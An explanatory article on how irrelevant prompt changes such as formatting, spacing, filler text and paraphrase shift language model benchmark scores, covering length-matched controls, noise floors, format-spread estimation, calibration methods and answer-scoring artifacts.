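# How irrelevant prompt changes affect language model outputs, and how to separate length from content

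## Irrelevant prompt changes and the problem of length

A large language model is a neural network that takes text from a user, called the prompt, and continues it a small piece at a time. When the prompt is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. Researchers test a model by asking it hundreds or thousands of questions and counting the correct answers.

That count depends partly on things that have no bearing on the questions. A model may answer a problem correctly, then get it wrong after someone replaces a colon with a dash, swaps a word for a synonym, or types a row of dots below the question. This is a nuisance for anyone comparing two models, and a harder problem for anyone testing whether text added to a prompt helps. Suppose a developer puts a page of advice in front of every question and the score goes up. The advice may have informed the answers, but the page also made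 the prompt longer and moved the question to a later position, as an irrelevant page would have done.

Experimenters try to tell these causes apart with a length-matched control, which replaces the useful text with irrelevant text that has the same number of tokens. The way a model processes a prompt helps explain why they need this control and why its result takes some care to interpret.

### How a prompt becomes tokens

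Before the model processes a prompt, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. A token is often a word or part of a word. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, a byte-pair tokenizer builds its list by splitting a body of text into bytes and then repeatedly merging the most frequent pair into a new token. It encodes new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens.

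But a slightly different text can give very different tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example from the tokenizer of Gemma 2, a Google model. The sentence "This is a string, or is it?" becomes nine tokens, not counting a start marker. The same sentence with its capitals scrambled becomes thirteen. Only the "a", the comma, the "or" and the question mark keep their token numbers, and all four appear at later positions.

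Spacing is even less predictable because tokenizers handle it differently. Some tokenizers described in *TokSuite* (2025) collapse tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into a single space, so an extra blank line never reaches the model. Others give every whitespace character its own token, so the same blank line makes the prompt longer.

The length of a text in tokens depends on both the text and the model. *MWE-ECL* (2026), a test of whether models use information from far back in a prompt, adds filler with a nominal length of 128K tokens. The resulting prompt is about 136,671 tokens long on a DeepSeek model and 153,552 on a Qwen model. Two texts that have the same length for one model may therefore differ in length for another.

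### Positions and attention

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It also needs a record of each token's position in the prompt, since the rest of the calculation does not track order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The original transformer adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on position. Many later models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate parts of the vectors by an amount that grows with the position. With these embeddings, when the model compares two tokens, position affects the comparison only through the distance between them (*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, 2025).

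The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens. The layer computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that $i$ may draw on, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{z_{im}}}$$

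Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The output for token $i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A mask removes every token after $i$ from the calculation, so the sum in the denominator stops at $i$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

The mask stops the question's tokens from attending to later text, so filler placed after the question cannot change the vectors the model computes for the question. It can change only what the model computes afterwards, including the answer. Filler placed before the question can change both.

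An added token need not carry any information to have an effect. The weights have to sum to one, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out, whether or not any of the visible tokens is useful. A dot that contributes nothing still takes some weight (the exponential in the formula is never exactly zero), and that weight has to come from other tokens. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) gives the name attention dilution to the fall in a fixed passage's share of attention as the sequence around it grows. If all scores came from the same distribution, a passage of $l_{\text{pre}}$ tokens in a sequence of $l$ tokens would receive an expected share of

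$$\mathbb{E}[A_P] = \frac{l_{\text{pre}}}{l}$$

If attention scores were uniform, a 50-token question would get half the attention in a 100-token prompt and a quarter in a 200-token prompt. The formula describes a model that doesn't distinguish useful tokens from useless ones. Real scores are far from uniform, and a trained model may give dots so little weight that the question loses hardly any attention.

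Attention also varies with position. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), tokens at the beginning and end of the context receive more attention regardless of their relevance, and the very first tokens act as "attention sinks", which absorb attention when no other token is strongly relevant. A paragraph of filler at the front therefore moves the question out of a position that receives more attention. Filler between the question and the answer leaves the question in place but puts it further from the answer. *MWE-ECL* acknowledges that its filler increases both the prompt's length and this distance, so its main comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

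Adding tokens to a prompt also adds computation. Each token passes through every layer, and later tokens can use what the layers computed there. A hundred dots after a question contain no hint of the answer, but they give the model a hundred more positions at which to compute before it answers. Some researchers therefore study whether models use filler tokens for reasoning they don't write out. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) examines this possibility but does not attribute improvements to extra computation alone, because inserted tokens also change positions and attention patterns and may act as a cue about how to proceed.

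### Four kinds of irrelevant change

In the literature, "perturbation" refers to several things that are better kept separate. The examples in the table are invented, and all start from the same prompt: "Question: A train leaves at 3:40 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?"

| Kind of change | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Format | "QUESTION - A train leaves at 3:40 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" |
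| Rephrasing | "Question: If a 95-minute train journey starts at 3:40, at what time does it end?" |
| Filler | The original question, then the numbers from 1 to 100 |
| Irrelevant text that looks relevant | The original question, with "The train before it took 80 minutes" in the middle |

A format change alters a prompt's separators, spacing, letter case or layout but not its words. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) define these changes precisely with a small grammar. A prompt consists of fields, each with a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they combine the same descriptors in the same way. The grammar allows changes to a descriptor's letter case but does not allow synonyms, and this restriction justifies the assumption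 that equivalent formats have the same meaning.

Rephrasing a question doesn't guarantee that its meaning stays the same. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes paraphrases, reordered clauses and synonyms among its minor changes to a question, and someone has to judge in each case whether the new wording asks the same thing. If the model's answer changes, it may be because the paraphrase changed the meaning of the question.

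Baherwani and colleagues define filler as a fixed sequence that stays the same for every question. Filler therefore cannot carry information about any particular answer, and we can know this without judging its meaning. There is no such guarantee for irrelevant text that looks relevant. *Beyond Confidence* includes a "minor distractor sentence" among its changes, and a sentence of that sort can mislead a model. If the model mistakes 80 minutes for the length of the journey, it will answer 5:00 instead of 5:15. That error would come from the sentence's content, and its length of about ten tokens may have played no part.

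*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of models that repair their own code, uses two kinds of irrelevant text. One condition replaces the useful facts about an error with a content-free block in the same layout. Another inserts a genuine-looking error report from a different problem. Only this report contains information the model could mistakenly act on.

All four kinds of change can also alter the prompt's length. A format change or a paraphrase can add tokens, as the Gemma example shows, so an experimenter may vary length without meaning to.

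### Sampling and the noise floor

To attribute a change in score to a change in the prompt, one must first know how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same. A model outputs a set of probabilities, and the software usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the same prompt can lead to different answers at temperatures above zero. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should in theory be the same every time.

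In practice it often is not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to how servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions, which slightly shifts the probabilities. When the laboratory ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero, it got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Reproducibility* that such shifts are largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1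 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1.

The variation in results across reruns of the identical prompt is the noise floor. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark on counting objects in images, measures it before making any comparison. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across reruns, two single runs count as different only when the gap between them exceeds roughly

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$$

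The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both runs are noisy, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the gap has to be about 2.8 points. *DecoyCount* notes that its reruns bound only the variation from sampling, and that a different implementation of the same test could add more.

An effect may exceed the sampling noise and still be no larger than what any harmless rewording of the prompt would cause. *Compared to What?* (2026) treats exceeding the noise as the minimum and also applies a stricter test, comparing the effect with the variation that ordinary paraphrases produce. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise measures reruns of one prompt separately from changes to its surface form. A model whose answers barely change on a rerun may still give different ones when the layout changes.

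### Three conditions instead of two

If the developer only compares scores before and after adding the page of advice, they can't separate the effect of what the advice says from the effect of the tokens it adds. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which studies how solved examples in a prompt change a model's internal vectors, calls this confound "unresolvable" without random text or some other length-matched control. The developer can address it by running a third condition with such a control.

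Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on the original prompt, $A_F$ the accuracy with filler, and $A_C$ the accuracy with useful text of the same length in the same place. Then

$$A_C - A_0 = (A_F - A_0) + (A_C - A_F)$$

The left side is the apparent gain from the useful text. On the right, $A_F - A_0$ is the filler effect and $A_C - A_F$ is the content effect.

In an invented example, a model answers 60.0% of questions correctly with the original prompt, 64.5% with filler and 70.0% with useful text of equal length. Of the 10-point gain, 4.5 points came with the filler, which contained no information about any question, and 5.5 came from replacing the filler with useful text. Without the filler condition, the developer would have attributed all 10 points to the content of the useful text, nearly twice the 5.5 points it added over filler.

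All three accuracies are measurements, and an error in $A_F$ shifts the filler effect and the content effect in opposite directions. If chance puts $A_F$ one point too high, the filler effect comes out one point too large and the content effect one point too small. We discuss later how many questions and runs are needed to separate the two effects reliably.

The equation holds for any filler because $A_F$ cancels, so it can't show whether the filler was a sensible choice. If a different filler of the same length had given 58.0% (again an invented figure), the filler effect would be −2.0 points and the content effect 12.0, and the total would still be 10. Both splits are correct, but they measure different things because a content effect is always a gain over a particular filler.

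All filler changes more than a prompt's length. Any added text changes positions and attention, and two fillers with equal token counts can receive different amounts of attention because their keys differ. Filler also changes what kind of text the prompt appears to be. A prompt that ends in a hundred numbers resembles a list, and a model may continue it as one. Baherwani and colleagues describe some fillers as shifting a model's "behavioral mode". In experiments with recent models, scores rose with one filler and fell with another.

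One way to separate length from content is to use a control that resembles the useful text in everything but its subject. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compares data-science guidance with coherent instructions for arranging an office-supply station, which have the same kind of headings, steps and examples. The guidance on preparing data is 725 tokens long and its control is 721 by one tokenizer, or 718 and 724 by another. Subtracting the model's score with the control from its score with the guidance removes any gain due to length or instructional format. If the control had been 725 dots, any benefit from the format would have been counted as an effect of content.

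However, the model may act on a control that looks relevant enough, like the error report from the wrong problem in *Form, Not Content?*. $A_F$ then falls for a reason unrelated to length, which makes the useful text seem to contribute more than it did.

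## Changing separators, spacing and letter case

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that format changes mostly affected the outputs of the models of the time, even though such changes leave every word of a prompt in place. Those models and the largest gaps measured on them are long out of date, but later researchers still use the study's grammar for prompt formats and its measure of sensitivity.

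### Generating equivalent formats

The grammar's first rule writes a field as

$$B_1(d, s, f) = f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle$$

where $d$ is the descriptor, $f$ sets its letter case and $s$ is the separator. A second rule joins several fields with a spacing string $c$, such as a line break:

$$B_2^{(n)}(X_1, \ldots, X_n, c) = X_1\, c\, X_2\, c \cdots c\, X_n$$

A third rule makes lists of answer options, with a choice of numeral ("A", "1" or "II") and wrapper ("(A)" or "[A]"). To produce an equivalent format, a program keeps the descriptors and rules and picks new values for everything else from fixed sets of values that people commonly write.

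A few restrictions rule out odd combinations. For example, if all the fields are on one line, no separator may contain a line break. Two separators that match in the original must still match after the change. If the answer options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction above them must change too, so that the model is never told to answer "A" when the list has no A.

Here is one question in two formats. The model's task is to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they involve: gender, profession, race or religion. The passage is invented, but the formats come from the experiment.

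```
passage:My neighbour is an accountant, so he must be boring.
answer:
```

```
passage My neighbour is an accountant, so he must be boring.
answer
```

Accuracy on this task was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% with spaces in their place. Random guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so a score as low as 4.3% suggests that the colons biased the model towards particular wrong labels.

The effect of a formatting change depends on the task, so the stereotype example doesn't show that colons are generally worse. On another task, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%, while on a third, removing that space raised it from 41.8% to 61.6%. Sclar and colleagues chose these cases because the differences were large. Across all 53 of their tasks, about 11% of such single changes moved accuracy by five points or more. Under a second scoring rule, the version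 with colons did better even in the stereotype example, by 61.2% to 33.2%.

### Spread, and how FormatSpread estimates it

For a set of equivalent formats $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the spread is the difference between the best and the worst accuracy:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i\, m(p_i) - \min_i\, m(p_i)$$

Adding formats can never narrow the spread, so a spread from ten formats is a lower bound on the full range. Going from 10 formats to 20 added at least five points on about 17% of tasks. But part of any measured spread is due to chance. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 60%, and an experimenter tested each on a different set of 1,000 questions, the best and worst results would still differ by nearly five points on average. Using the same questions for every format, as the 2023 experiment did, reduces the gap due to chance.

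Running 2,500 questions in each of 320 formats takes 800,000 runs of the model. FormatSpread estimates the spread from a smaller number of runs, $E$. It treats choosing which formats to test as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a limited number of trials must be divided among options whose average results are unknown. It uses most of its runs on formats that may be the best or the worst.

For each format, the program keeps a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is after $S_i$ correct answers to $N_i$ questions:

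$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\; \beta + N_i - S_i)$$

In every round, the program draws one value $\theta_i$ for each format, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's counts. A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tested again. After $E/2$ runs, the program keeps its counts but starts choosing the format with the lowest draw, to find the worst one.

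The starting values set each distribution's mean to the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 60%, then $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 7.5$. Suppose a new format gets 8 of its first 20 questions right. Its distribution becomes Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of about 48%, so the search for the best format is now less likely to test this one again.

With 51,200 runs for 320 formats, this method came within one accuracy point of the true spread, while dividing the same runs equally among the formats came within four. Accuracy does not change smoothly enough between formats to search by starting from one and repeatedly making small improvements. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so about a third of the time, as it would if the three accuracies came in random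 order.

### The results of 2023

The experiment used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were classification. The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Every prompt contained one or five few-shot examples, with the same examples in the same order across formats.

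With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The best-known figure from the work, a 76-point gap on LLaMA-2-13B, is the extreme case for a model released in 2023 and is a poor guide to what a user of a current model should expect.

Larger models were still sensitive to format. In a search over 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, but it was scored differently, so the two models' figures are not directly comparable. Adding examples to the prompt did little to reduce the spread. On LLaMA-2-70B, a quarter of tasks had a spread of at least 29.2 points with one example, and a quarter had at least 31.0 with five. The instruction-tuned Falcon model also remained sensitive to format.

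Some parts of a format affected accuracy more predictably than others. Sclar and colleagues tried 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks and grouped the results by one feature at a time. The choice of separator gave clearly different accuracies (meaning the middle halves of two distributions did not overlap) on 43% of tasks, the style of numeral on 45%, and letter case on 3%. Changing the case could still affect accuracy in a particular format, but the case alone did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

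### Comparing models in a single format

Sensitivity to format is a bigger problem for benchmarks because the formats that work better for one model often work worse for another. When one format did worse than another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did worse on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 56% between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% between the two Falcon models.

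The consequence is easier to see if we write the accuracy of model $m$ in format $p$ as a sum:

$$a_{m,p} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{m,p}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how much better or worse the model is than average, $\beta_p$ is the effect of the format on all models, and $\gamma_{m,p}$ is whatever the format does to this model in particular. The difference between two models tested in the same format is

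$$a_{1,p} - a_{2,p} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1,p} - \gamma_{2,p})$$

The shared effect $\beta_p$ cancels, but the $\gamma$ terms do not. Suppose the first model is two points better on average, but the chosen format lowers its score by five points and doesn't affect the second model (invented figures). The second model will then score three points higher on the benchmark. A larger test set will make this misleading result look more certain without correcting it, because the five points are a real effect of that format.

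In the 2023 data, when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% probability that the other led by at least two points in a different format. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals.

Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a range over several formats. Averaging over formats also helps, because the $\gamma$ terms partly cancel. A developer who will use only one format can reasonably test in that one. Comparisons between prompts for a single model also need several formats, because a filler effect measured in one format includes any interaction between that format and the filler.

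### Methods for reducing the sensitivity

Two years later, *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several proposed remedies under the same conditions. It used 52 Natural Instructions tasks, with 1,000 questions from each, and eight open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two few-shot examples. For each task, the study compared each remedy's spread over ten formats with the baseline's.

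Batch Calibration did best at reducing the spread. It assumes that a format pushes the model towards certain labels whatever the question, and it removes that push by subtracting each label's average log-probability over a batch of $B$ questions:

$$\hat{y}^{(i)} = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x^{(j)}) \right]$$

If the colons in the stereotype task make "religion" more probable for every passage, the average for "religion" also rises, and subtracting the average cancels the increase. But if nine passages in ten are about professions, the average for "profession" is high because that label is usually correct, and subtracting that average wrongly lowers the label's score. In a test where one class made up 90% of the questions, Batch Calibration's performance fell more than any other method's.

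| Method | How it works | Result on the eight open models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Subtracts each label's average score | Higher accuracy on all eight, significantly lower spread on six | Needs fairly even classes, works only for classification |
| Template Ensembles | Averages label probabilities over several formats | Significantly lower spread on four | Lower accuracy, one run per format |
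| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers whose probability varies when random tokens change | Last of the five methods ranked for prediction quality | Several runs per question |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added weights on prompts in many formats | Much higher accuracy, but lower spread on only one | Accuracy below the baseline when the training data came from elsewhere |
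| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different outputs for different formats | Higher spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning without the penalty | Did not achieve its purpose |

The two fine-tuning results are surprising because one would expect a model trained on many formats to become insensitive to format. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, based on experiments with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Their prompts differed in wording and structure as well as layout, so this was a harder test than changing separators.

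A consistency penalty made a model's outputs more similar on the kinds of task it trained on, at least for the Llama models, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. Training on varied prompts had already removed most of the disagreement the penalty was meant to remove.

Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the way they grouped training examples affected the results. A model learns by adjusting its parameters after each batch of examples. When a batch contained all the versions of a prompt, the versions pushed 57–64% of the parameters in opposite directions. Using a single version per batch avoided this conflict. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the worst prompt's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 0.210 to 0.363. But the benefit was less reliable on larger models, and several training methods significantly lowered the worst score on Llama 3.1 8B. Every method left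 a large gap between the best and worst prompts, as much as 40–57% of performance.

### Larger models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the same tasks. On individual tasks, changing the format could still shift either large model's score by 8 to 10 points.

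They take this as a sign that scale makes models more robust. That may be right, but these large models differ from the small ones in training as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. In 2023, increasing size from 7 to 70 billion parameters did not remove the sensitivity within the LLaMA-2 family.

Batch Calibration and the original Template Ensembles need the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore ran each question in several formats and took a majority vote. This cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with slightly higher accuracy. Voting is less sensitive to a single bad format than averaging is. If three formats give the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.55 and a fourth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.425, so averaging picks the wrong label, while voting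 picks the correct one by three to one.

Both of these models date from 2025, and ten classification and multiple-choice tasks are a narrow sample. A poster by Seleznyov and colleagues adds a set of written-out mathematics problems, where sensitivity depended heavily on the model and the method of choosing tokens. Neither this work nor the 2026 study by Sadrieh and Štefánik tests formats on a frontier model released in 2026, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is uncertain, and the 2023 figures can't be used to estimate it.

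### How a template affects the model's calculations

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause inside the model. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors that represent them at some layer. Let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the correct next token $y$. If the vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives

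$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so approximately

$$\left| \Delta \log \pi \right| \le \left\| \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \right\| \cdot \left\| h_1 - h_0 \right\|$$

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes as the vector moves, and the second is how far apart the two prompts are. If their product were near zero, both prompts would have to give nearly the same probability.

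Liu and Chu measured both factors on eleven models of at most 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates (the fixed text around a question) and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the bound grew with it. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly brought images of the same class closer together until its final stage. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, and that this is why the outputs differ.

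The comparison with the image classifier is weaker than it looks. The classifier's vectors were first rescaled to length one, and two such vectors can never be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from vectors that were not rescaled. Vectors in a transformer often get longer from layer to layer, and this alone can increase the distance between two of them, even if they point in much the same direction.

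A high upper bound also allows a large difference in the output but doesn't guarantee one. The straight-line approximation works best for vectors that are close together, so it is least reliable in the late layers, where the bound is highest. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

They have more direct evidence. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This is evidence that the distance contributes to sensitivity, though some reduction is expected when two calculations continue from the same vector.

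They also found that, on Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the vector furthest, followed by stray spaces, flipped capitals and extra punctuation. Replacing words with synonyms moved it least. This order matches how much each change disturbs the tokens, since a synonym leaves most of them as they were. It doesn't match how much each change affects meaning, because a synonym can alter what a sentence says, unlike a doubled space.

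Liu and Chu also studied logits, the scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. They used a regression to divide the variation in these scores between the template and the question. The template accounted for significantly more of the variation than the question on every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

A template could account for most of the variation in logits and still rarely change the answer, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose one template gives options A and B logits of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. Both logits rise by five, but the model prefers A by the same margin. To find out how often a template changes the answer, one has to compare the answers directly.

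### Word choice

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied changes to a prompt's wording, which go further than changes to its format. It used 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A Gemini model wrote ten new versions of each instruction, a Qwen model answered the original and the new versions, and a Grok model scored the answers from 1 to 100.

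For each instruction they calculated the mean and the standard deviation of the eleven scores. The two were closely related:

$$\text{mean} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

Instructions with high average scores also had stable scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and suggest that the same features of a prompt's language affect both quality and stability.

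Part of the relationship follows from the arithmetic, though. No score can exceed 100, so a group with an average of 95 has little room to vary. A single failure also lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If one of eleven scores of 90 drops to 35, the mean falls from 90 to 85 and the standard deviation rises from zero to about 16. The scoring may have added variation too, because the judging model had instructions to use the full scale and to give different scores even to answers that differed only slightly.

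Two of the ten new versions simply paraphrased the instruction, but others added unrelated facts, made the request vaguer, changed its tone or inserted typing errors. The added facts made the prompt longer, so their effect on the score mixes the effects of length and distraction. The standard deviation combines the effects of all these changes with the ordinary variation between answers.

Xie and colleagues then found that technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" were unusually common in the instructions with high, stable scores. A program that rewrote prompts to include more of these terms and directions reduced the standard deviation on all six types of task they tried.

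| Task | Mean score, original prompt | Mean score, rewritten prompt | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.17 | 83.22 | 12.96 | 7.73 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.50 | 80.32 | 14.15 | 9.53 |
| Mathematics | 75.70 | 78.48 | 13.08 | 10.09 |
| Format conversion | 80.76 | 84.65 | 11.82 | 8.41 |
| Health questions | 83.49 | 81.47 | 8.71 | 4.33 |
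| Creative writing | 78.85 | 72.55 | 9.13 | 4.28 |

In creative writing and health, the answers became more consistent but slightly worse on average. Xie and colleagues think the added constraints rule out some of the best answers along with the worst.

Their example shows why these gains are hard to attribute to word choice. The original prompt is a request for a Python function to sort a list. The rewritten one is a request for the QuickSort algorithm, with a mention of empty lists, a target for average running time and a requirement that the result be a new list. Much of this is new information about what the user wants, so a model that follows it will give more uniform answers. The new prompt is also several times as long, and the experiment has no length-matched control.

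## How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

A benchmark score depends on both the model's answers and how a program marks them. If a new format leads a model to give the same correct answer in a form the program cannot read, the score falls and the model looks sensitive to format. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way.

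### Ways of marking an answer

In answer extraction, a program searches the response for a pattern such as "The answer is (A)". *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses several patterns and counts a response as wrong if none of them matches. In a manual check of 200 responses, these patterns extracted the answer correctly 98.5% of the time. But the same pattern can work less well on some models than on others. In *ABCD* (2026), a pattern based on the words "answer is" matched over 95% of the responses from most models but only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

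Two of the prompt templates that Hua and colleagues used show how answer extraction can produce a spread in scores. One has the model reply "I have chosen option [choice]", and the other "The answer is [choice]". Suppose the correct option is B and the model picks it both times. A program that looks only for "answer is" and a letter will mark "I have chosen option B" wrong, even though the model followed its instructions.

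Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $r$ the share of its responses that the program can read. If unreadable responses count as wrong, and correct and incorrect answers are equally readable, the measured accuracy is

$$a_{\text{obs}} = a\,r$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the scoring program marks any response it can't read as wrong. The model scores 76% in a format where the program reads 95% of responses, and 60% in one where it reads 75%. The 16-point difference comes entirely from the extraction rule. Filler that makes a model stop using the requested answer format would also lower $r$, the share of responses the program can read, and the resulting drop in score would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

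Likelihood scoring takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without reading the response. The program often compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token of the response. This made sense for early models that could not follow instructions, but a modern model may start its response with something other than an option letter.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four small models to reply with a single letter, but Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:". On 56.8% of questions, its most probable first letter differed from the answer it wrote. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 30.2% when scored by the first token and 50.8% when scored by the written answer. Mistral 7B usually began with the letter, and its two scores were almost equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token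 scoring was more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were.

Written answers still changed when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. Llama 2 7B's answers had an entropy of 1.04 bits when scored by the first token and 0.68 bits when scored by the written text. An entropy of zero would mean the answer never changed.

The third method uses a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and checks whether the answer in the response matches the correct one in meaning. It can accept both "I have chosen option B" and "The answer is B" without a separate rule for each.

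### Rescoring the same models with a judge

Hua and colleagues compared these methods on seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 12 templates per dataset with help from GPT-4o and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The templates varied the instructions, the numbering of the options and the requested form of the answer, so they changed more than the format in the strict sense.

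The six datasets needed different conventional scorers. For the three multiple-choice sets (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), Hua and colleagues used likelihood scoring on the four open models. For NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, the scorer counted the words that the response shared with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word of two matches. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so the combined score is

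$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.5$$

and a fully correct answer gets half credit. MATH had a more careful extraction program, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no official rule-based scorer.

The largest difference was for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 (chance level) to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but twelve values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.) Llama 2 7B, an older model, had a standard deviation of 0.141 with the conventional scorer and 0.018 with the judge, and its mean accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56.

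Hua and colleagues also tested whether the ranking of the models stayed the same across templates. For $K$ models, where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under two templates, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. Its last column comes from human annotators, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 templates.

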